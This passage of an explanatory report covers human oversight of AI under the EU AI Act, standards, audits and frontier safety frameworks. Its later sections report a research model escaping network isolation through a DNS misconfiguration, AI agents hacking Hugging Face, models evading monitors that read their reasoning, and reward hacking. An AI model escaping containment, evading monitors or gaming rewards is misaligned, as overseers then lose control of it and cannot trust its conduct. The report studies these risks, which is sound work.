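Green's premise about people is too broad, because the experiments described earlier found that reviewers improve decisions when they are better at the task than the tool. A weaker version of his argument still holds, since it requires only that organisations rely on reviewers without checking whether they help, which Article 27 allows a council to do. His claim that oversight policies legitimise bad tools is harder to test. Some agencies would have bought the same tools without any policy, and their staff would then have had no duty to review anything. The AI Act also partly addresses the objection by requiring high-risk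 systems to be accurate as well as supervised.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision before adopting it, and support its plan for human oversight with empirical evidence. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For the council's hiring tool, the evidence might come from a trial with planted errors. If the recruiters missed most of them, the council would have to change the plan or give up the tool.

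One objection to Green's proposal is the time it takes. The test with planted errors described earlier took a recruiter 40 hours, although councils that use the same tool could share results. Another objection is that the council must justify the new tool but never its existing way of hiring, which may be biased. A good justification would compare the two, which would also teach the council something about its recruiters. The procedure seems worth the time for decisions on jobs, benefits or liberty, but not for software that books meeting rooms.

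Green writes about governments, so it is less clear who would approve a supermarket's plan. In Germany a works council, which represents a company's employees, must already agree to the employer's guidelines for selecting staff, including any the employer draws up with AI. The council could judge whether recruiters have enough time to review files, but it does not represent the applicants.

### Distrust of overseers, and blame for them

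Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024) also starts from evidence that overseers are unreliable, but concentrates on the institutions around them. Laux derives six principles from democratic constitutions, which assume that office-holders may be incompetent or self-interested. Overseers should have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively, hold limited powers, be accountable to courts or other reviewers, and work transparently.

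At the supermarket chain, the recruiter might write a short reason whenever she accepts or overrides a score near the cut-off. She could move to other work every few months, which would also help her keep her skill at judging CVs without the tool. Someone else would control the tool's settings, and a colleague who had not seen her verdict would review any complaint from an applicant. The chain could publish how often its reviewers overrule the tool.

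Written reasons may turn into stock phrases, and overseers who decide together may copy one another's mistakes or leave problems to each other. Giving them separate tasks, as in the earlier example of the interview tool, reduces these risks. A large chain could afford this, but a shop with one manager could not. For small employers, the useful parts of Laux's proposal are probably rotation and written reasons.

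In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes people who oversee a system and are blamed for its failure although they had little control over it. They protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, people had to take over with confusing information when something went wrong, and public accounts focused on their mistakes.

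Elish's idea is harder to apply to a 2018 crash in Arizona, where Uber's self-driving test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had neglected her job, and if overseers never bore blame, they would have less reason to pay attention. But federal investigators criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Elish's idea is most convincing as a point about how much of the blame overseers should bear. The driver was the only person convicted, although Uber had designed her job, which was to watch a car that usually drove well.

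The AI Act places its duties and fines on the chain, not on the recruiter personally. But Article 26 does not stop the chain from disciplining her, either for missing an error or for overriding the tool too often. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) points out in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards* that the EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps such as Uber, has its own rules on human oversight and review. These stricter rules protect overseers from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, and require a person to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. They could extend similar protection to the recruiter, because the AI Act lets them pass laws on employers' use of AI that favour workers.

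### What companies ask of their customers

Companies that sell access to AI models also require their customers to keep people involved. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment and credit, without human review. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has a similar rule for automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 requires that, for high-risk uses, a qualified professional review the content or decision before it becomes final and the customer disclose that it used AI. Anthropic said that these requirements apply when the output reaches consumers, so they may not cover a tool whose scores only a recruiter sees.

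These policies require less than Article 26. They do not require the reviewer to have enough time or the authority to disagree, nor do they require evidence that she catches errors. The developer is also badly placed to enforce its policy, because it cannot see what happens in the chain's offices and its main sanction is to cut off a paying customer.

Developers' business terms pass further responsibility to customers. OpenAI's, for example, make the customer responsible for checking whether an output is accurate and suitable for its purpose. The chain may have no contract with the model's developer, but the software firm accepts the developer's terms and can write similar ones into its own contract, so that the chain answers for every hiring decision. Developers can reasonably argue that they do not know what makes a good warehouse worker and that only the chain can hire more recruiters.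 But the chain cannot find out why the model misreads CVs with two columns.

Article 25 of the AI Act corrects part of this imbalance. It requires a company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such contracts. Article 25 does not require a similar agreement between the software firm and the chain, which has to rely on the instructions for use. Their contract can settle who compensates whom, but it cannot release the firm from its duties on design or the chain from its duties on staffing.

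The chain should therefore negotiate for what the instructions may leave out, such as error rates for each CV layout, the reading time the firm assumed for each file, and notice before an update changes the scores. In return, it could agree to report the mistakes its recruiters find. A large chain can probably get these terms, but a corner shop that buys the same tool online will have to accept whatever the firm offers.

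## Testing and certifying high-risk systems before sale

The AI Act requires the software firm to complete a conformity assessment before selling its hiring tool, to check that the tool meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The firm does the whole assessment itself, and no authority or outside laboratory examines the tool first. The value of the check therefore depends on how honestly the firm tests its tool and how precise the requirements are.

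### From the risk file to the CE mark

The work starts with risk management under Article 9, which requires the firm to identify what could go wrong when customers use the tool as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways, reduce those risks, and judge whether the remaining ones are acceptable. The firm must also test the tool against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a threshold afterward because the tool passes it.

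Article 10 requires training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The firm must also check the data for biases. If the tool learned from the CVs of past warehouse staff, most of them men, the firm would have to find out whether the tool marks women down.

The firm then writes technical documentation on the tool's design, data, test results and oversight measures, and keeps it for ten years. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, which sets out in writing, for example, who approves design changes and who handles complaints.

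The firm follows Annex VI for the assessment. It checks its quality management system against Article 17, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it built the tool, and will monitor it after sale, as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance, and adds the CE mark, used on many goods to show that they meet EU rules. Finally, it registers itself and the tool in the EU database. If it later changes the tool substantially, it must repeat the assessment.

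### Which systems need an outside check

Some systems do need an outside examiner, called a notified body, which is a testing organisation that a member state has designated for the job. The rules in Article 43 depend on the type of system:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, education and credit | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
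| Other high-risk biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices and toys | Whoever checks the product under its own law, usually a notified body |

A manufacturer of a regulated product can sometimes skip the notified body's assessment by following harmonised standards. *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (Mondaq, 2026) reports the Commission's view that the product is still high-risk, so the manufacturer must still meet the AI requirements.

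Most listed uses fall under self-assessment because, according to the Act's preamble, professional certifiers have long experience with product safety, but the risks of AI in hiring or education are of a different kind. Lawmakers therefore limited outside checks "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can extend these checks to the other listed uses without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

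That reason concerns capacity and does not show that self-assessment is adequate. Oddly, a toy with an AI safety part may need an outside examination, while a tool that rejects 340 job applicants a day does not. But a notified body with no experience of recruitment might only confirm that the paperwork was complete, and the firm could then show its certificate to anyone who complained.

### How a standard creates a presumption

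The firm's biggest difficulty is that the requirements are broad. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Since 1985, EU product legislation has set the essential requirements and left the technical detail to European standards. For AI, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations whose members are the national standards bodies, to write standards in ten areas, including risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.

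According to the European Commission, the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard means that authorities must prove a system does not comply. If an authority suspects that the hiring tool marks down applicants with foreign names, it can still act against a firm that followed the standard on data, but it must prove the breach.

Each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act, and a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply only with the articles listed in that annex.

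### One standard in force, and a postponed law

By early December 2026, providers could rely on one such standard, EN 18286, on quality management. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes it as the first harmonised standard supporting the Act and says it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The software firm can therefore use the standard to set up its procedures, but doing so creates no presumption that the tool is accurate, that its data is representative or that a recruiter can supervise it.

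The drafts on those subjects are less advanced. The risk management draft went out for comment in May 2026, and German consultation on the human oversight draft ended only in October. In 2025, CEN and CENELEC sped up the work, aimed to finish the whole set by the end of 2026, and gave a small group of experts six of the most delayed drafts to finish.

Part of the delay came from disagreement. In 2024 the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* reported that the drafters had often struggled to agree on which standards to write and what each should cover. They also could not use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for Article 17, because the European Commission rejected it on the grounds that its idea of risk and its overall aim differ from the Act's. The Joint Research Centre had noted that international AI standards tend to protect the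 goals of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects the people whom the AI affects, such as a wrongly rejected applicant.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The high-risk duties were then due to start in August 2026. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral, and called harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance. Without them, each provider would have had to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and makers of biometric systems would have lost the option of self-assessment.

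The Commission first proposed that the duties start once standards and other support were available, and no later than a set date. Parliament and the governments preferred fixed dates, so the duties for hiring tools will begin in December 2027 even if some standards are still missing. The Act lets the Commission write substitutes for standards, known as common specifications. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

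### Private bodies and public rights

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making would take place in the standards bodies. For example, CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". If a tool rejects 340 people a day, one firm could accept that 5% of those rejections are mistakes, or 17 people, while a stricter firm could set the limit at 1%, or about three people, and both could follow the standard. The draft has an annex on interference with fundamental rights, but it is explanatory and not binding.

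A single threshold is unlikely to suit both a CV-screening tool and an insulin pump. The Joint Research Centre accepted that standards may not be able to prescribe thresholds for every system, but it expected them to contain clear criteria for choosing one. Under the Commission's stricter checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices. A draft that lets the provider decide how many wrong rejections are tolerable will have trouble meeting that test unless the final version narrows the choice.

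In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, about how the standards are made. It relied on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice: *James Elliott Construction* (2016), which treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), which found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The group argued that if standards are law, the public should know who writes them. It wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings to be published, and it wanted a better balance between large companies and everyone else.

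The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the rulings do not cover drafts and minutes. It added that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, and that it did not hold the minutes or the experts' affiliations. It is right about the affiliations if the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Its claim about the minutes is less convincing, because five officials from the unit that supervises the Act have access to the committee's folders, and Commission officials attend its meetings.

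As evidence of the committee's balance, the Commission cited a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of its experts. But "independents" may include consultants, and the complaint was partly about whom the consultants work for. Headcount is also a poor measure of who has time to draft standards. The EU gives the European Trade Union Confederation an average of €366,000 a year for its work on standards in all fields, and a large technology company can easily spend more than that on AI standards alone.

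Outsiders to industry still have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in all the working groups and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Once a standard has been cited, Parliament or a member state can also lodge a formal objection to it, and the Commission may then withdraw it. The Commission's most practical argument for involving industry is that companies know the technology and have to apply the standards.

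The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports no maladministration and finds that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and suggested how. Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether these private bodies are open enough.

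The faster procedure may make the problem worse. Several members of the drafting committee warned that it could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. The EESC's *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, an opinion from the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, argues that standards should remain technical tools and must not regulate workers' rights or working conditions. That limit is sensible, but a standard on overseeing a hiring tool will be hard to keep within it, because the time a recruiter gets for each file is a working condition.

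### Turning legal requirements into checks

While the standards are late, researchers have tried to work out what an assessor should do. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, December 2025) sorts the Act's duties into eleven requirements. Seven come from the 2019 ethics guidelines, and the others are quality management, risk management, documentation and record keeping. The paper breaks each requirement into smaller parts and matches these with verification methods from standards, audit manuals and research.

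They classify each method as a control, which examines procedures and safeguards, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. They also record whether it applies to the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the finished product. For the hiring tool, a control might confirm that the firm has a plan for bad data, while a test would involve giving the tool two-column CVs and counting the errors.

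The difference between tests and controls matters most for human oversight. Buscemi and colleagues list seven methods for technical robustness, five of which are tests, such as deliberately causing faults, but their seven methods for human oversight are all controls. An assessor would confirm, for instance, that logs record the system's actions, so this part of the mapping has the weakness that Langer and colleagues described in checklists. Buscemi and colleagues do not claim that the mapping is complete, and its users could add experiments with overseers.

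### What an outside auditor needs to see

Many scholars want independent auditors to examine high-risk systems. In the simplest kind of audit, the auditor has "black-box" access, meaning she can only send inputs to the system and read the outputs. She could, for example, submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. This is a good way to find a bias she already suspects.

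Submitting CVs to a hiring tool and checking the results is a poor way to find a failure that the auditor does not already suspect. Just 20 yes-or-no features in a CV, such as a career gap or a foreign diploma, give more than a million combinations, and the tool may go wrong on only a few of them. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues made the general argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor who can see a model's internal workings can search for failures far more efficiently, for instance by calculating which small change to an input would alter the output most, and can investigate why they occur. Casper and colleagues add that auditors need documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. These might show that the hiring tool was trained on the records of a supermarket that rarely hired people over 50.

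Developers object that such access could expose trade secrets or let someone steal the model. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work on the developer's premises or through a secure connection that lets them analyse a model without copying it. This seems feasible for a CV tool, whose theft would do limited harm.

The Act already reflects part of their argument. Under Annex VII, a notified body gets full access to training and test data when needed, and may run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It can examine the model only after other reasonable means have failed. But these powers apply only when a notified body does the assessment, which is not the case for most listed uses.

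Even an auditor with full access may be lenient if the company it audits chooses and pays it. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment there, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Providers under the AI Act also choose and pay their notified bodies, which gives those bodies the same incentive, though nobody has run the same experiment on AI audits.

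Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and to publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law covers only tools that largely replace human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. A missing report may therefore mean that the employer broke the law, uses no such tool, or decided that its recruiter's role exempted it. Under the AI Act, providers also judge for themselves whether a system is exempt because it performs only minor tasks, but they must at least register it.

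### Companies' internal reviews

Since 2019, Microsoft has reviewed what it calls sensitive uses of AI. Staff must report a project if its use or foreseeable misuse could affect somebody's legal status or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. A hiring tool would meet the first of these criteria. A central team then examines each reported project and may set conditions that go beyond the company's general standard. According to Microsoft's 2024 transparency report, there had been more than 900 submissions since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023.

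The review can end in a refusal to sell. In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had turned down a Californian police force that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras, because errors would have led police to stop innocent women and people from minorities too often. A conformity assessment does not address the decision to sell in the same way. If a use is not banned, the Act sets conditions for the system but leaves the provider to decide whether to sell it.

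Microsoft's process is otherwise weaker than the software firm's self-assessment, although in both a company judges its own work. The software firm must sign a declaration that can be used against it and keep a file that an authority can demand to see. Outsiders learn about Microsoft's reviews mostly from cases the company chooses to describe, and a job applicant could not use the team's conclusions to challenge a rejection.

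## Safety frameworks for the most capable models

Microsoft's reviewers can ask what customers will do with a product, but the developer of a frontier model also has to ask what the model can do, including things no honest customer would want. The largest developers describe how they do this in safety frameworks, which are published rules on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. Companies began writing these frameworks in 2023, before any law required them to, and the EU later adopted much of the same method in its Code of Practice.

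### From a named danger to a decision

A developer starts by identifying the dangers it will track. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

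For each danger, the developer then describes the capability that would make it a real risk. In biology, an OpenAI model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process without a person once connected to laboratory equipment.

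The next step is to test the model. OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks it sets in advance, and can follow them with slower studies by experts. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a criminal might find a way round the refusals, and treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a more direct test, in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without the model's help.

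If 4 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 14 of 40 succeed with it, the success rate rises from 10% to 35%. OpenAI doesn't say how large a rise counts as "meaningful" help, so its staff have to judge whether 25 percentage points is enough.

A model that OpenAI rates High needs safeguards against misuse before release and strong protection against theft during development. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development too, even if the company never plans to sell it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be, so it promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had.

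### Who decides, and who may relax the rules

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms and makes the final decision, which can be made without the group. A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but the framework does not require the board's approval beforehand.

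OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model with weaker ones. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that a refusal protects few people if the same help is available elsewhere. But if every developer adopted this clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one.

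In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code. Its threshold for harm is much lower than the older framework's, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. OpenAI (2026) said that the older framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting the older framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), because much of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

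Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the world might end up less safe. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publish safety goals and to produce a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make decisions under the policy. The board approves changes to it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the company's directors.

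Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds for its tests, so that the company has some warning before a model reaches one of these levels. Internal councils decide whether the safeguards are good enough. The third version, from September 2025, extended this review to some large internal uses of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Google has also written that its adoption of these rules may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. All three companies therefore make some of their precautions depend on what their competitors do.

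### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act makes the same steps a legal duty for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test their models with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make the models misbehave. The article has applied since August 2025, but it does not specify which capabilities are dangerous or how much risk is acceptable.

The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out the procedure. A provider that signs must write a framework and give the AI Office access to it. The framework must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, the provider defines tiers, preferably based on what a model can do, and states which tier it would find unacceptable.

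The frameworks come closest to testing human oversight in their risk tiers for loss of control. In OpenAI's version, a model reaches the second tier if it can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. At the third tier, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, which is fair, because a model that can evade detection may also evade the tests for that ability.

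The provider must also give the AI Office a model report when it puts a model on the market. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also state the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If the explanation depends on nobody stealing the model, for example, the provider would have to revisit the report after a theft. For its most capable models, the provider must review the report at least every six months. OpenAI will skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if a more capable model is less than a month away.

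Measure 8.1 of the Code requires a provider to allocate four responsibilities:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risks | A committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | The heads of research and product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking their work | A chief risk officer who does not run research or products |
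| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | Internal auditors or an outside assessor |

The third and fourth roles matter most because they put someone between the people who want to release a model and the board that hears about it afterwards. OpenAI gives oversight for EU purposes to the board of its Irish subsidiary and refers readers to its Preparedness Framework for more on how it governs releases. Under that framework, the Safety Advisory Group does something like support and monitoring, but its members need not be independent of research or product teams. The Irish board could presumably refuse to sell a model in the EU, but it is harder to see how it could stop a training run in the United States.

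### Who signed the Code

By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral. Google signed but warned that parts of the Code could slow approvals or expose trade secrets.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It objected that the rest would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. It must therefore show in another way that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties.

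Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The complaint has some basis, since Article 55 does not mention risk tiers or the four responsibilities. But Article 55 applies to Meta anyway, so by refusing, Meta mainly avoids committing to a particular procedure, and it has less guidance on how to comply.

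### OpenAI's pauses and its safety cases

The promise to halt a Critical model was first tested in August 2026. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, presented a Critical cybersecurity risk, and announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never paused development over safety before. The company also cited a July incident in which its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although Astra was not involved.

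On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described the safeguards the company now required at that level. In April 2025 OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework when it already had such a model. The halt rule worked in that OpenAI stopped and then strengthened its safeguards. However, the people who wrote the standard for continuing already knew which model had to meet it. By 5 November OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

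The second pause was less planned. On 20 September a research model in training got past its network isolation through a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and gained limited internet access. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (IT之家) says OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Work resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says frontier training now runs without live internet access, and teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break out of the isolated environment to find its weak points.

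During that pause OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to operate, and regulators of aviation and nuclear power have long used them. A safety case for a training run might include the claim that the model cannot reach the internet. The evidence would be a list of every connection out of the system and the results of attempts to escape, and one of the assumptions would be that all the network settings are correct. These assumptions need as much scrutiny as the evidence, since a single wrong setting was enough to make that claim false in the September incident.

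OpenAI wants such documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. In this later stage of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which leaves open how often it will.

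In August, Anthropic cited its 186-page risk report and argued that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026). By the end of November, it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay has served its purpose. The same is largely true of OpenAI's pauses. No outsider had to agree before OpenAI resumed training in October, though the company invited four outside organisations to work inside it in November.

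### Perplexity as a common limit

A company that pauses while its rivals carry on falls behind them. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could monitor their models better. He suggested basing the limits on perplexity and other measurements.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

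Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.04 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. OpenAI measures it on text the model was not trained on. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, roughly the second model's loss, but does not know what they will be.

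On 30 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could rise over time, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that they think even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what people intend, could slip beyond human control, and safeguards against misuse or disobedience would not prevent this. The first limit would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

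Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, and misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the comparison he drew between OpenAI's older models, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

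| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily game the measure and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a score instead of doing the task, so the limit might encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent.

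Pachocki's proposal already allows for "other measurements", so these objections apply mainly to using perplexity alone. There is also a good argument for including perplexity. Monitors often read the reasoning that a model writes out, and Kaplan accepts that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If so, falling loss is an early sign, visible before reinforcement learning starts, that these monitors are becoming less reliable.

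Kaplan would rather combine several measures. He wants to test finished models' general capabilities and their ability to evade monitors, track how much AI speeds up AI research, and bring outside auditors into the companies. He also wants a delay before a developer uses a new model to build the next. This combination seems a better basis for a limit, though it would be harder to agree on. Compute would not be a simple substitute, because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so a threshold at that level, which California's law uses, would miss them.

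Companies' results are also hard to compare because they split text into tokens differently. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft avoided this problem by testing one of its base models on OpenAI's own text with the same tokens, and got a loss of 0.819. A rival that does the same has to trust OpenAI's choice of text, and OpenAI has to let it see the test.

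The larger gap is the safety milestone that developers would have to reach before crossing the limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki's example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's reasoning. Until developers agree on how well that successor must work, they could all accept the same limit and still disagree about when they may cross it.

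### How scholars score the frameworks

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed seven criteria for grading companies' safety frameworks from A to F. The criteria cover whether a framework would reduce risk if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders could tell if it did.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray, Simeon Campos and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

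Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate. Such a number would determine whether an increase of 25 points in the earlier test with novices is too much. Most also did not say clearly which capabilities would make them pause development, or search systematically for risks they had not thought of. Several of the same researchers work at SaferAI, a French non-profit. Its July 2025 ratings put Anthropic first with 35%, ahead of OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22% and Google DeepMind with 20%.

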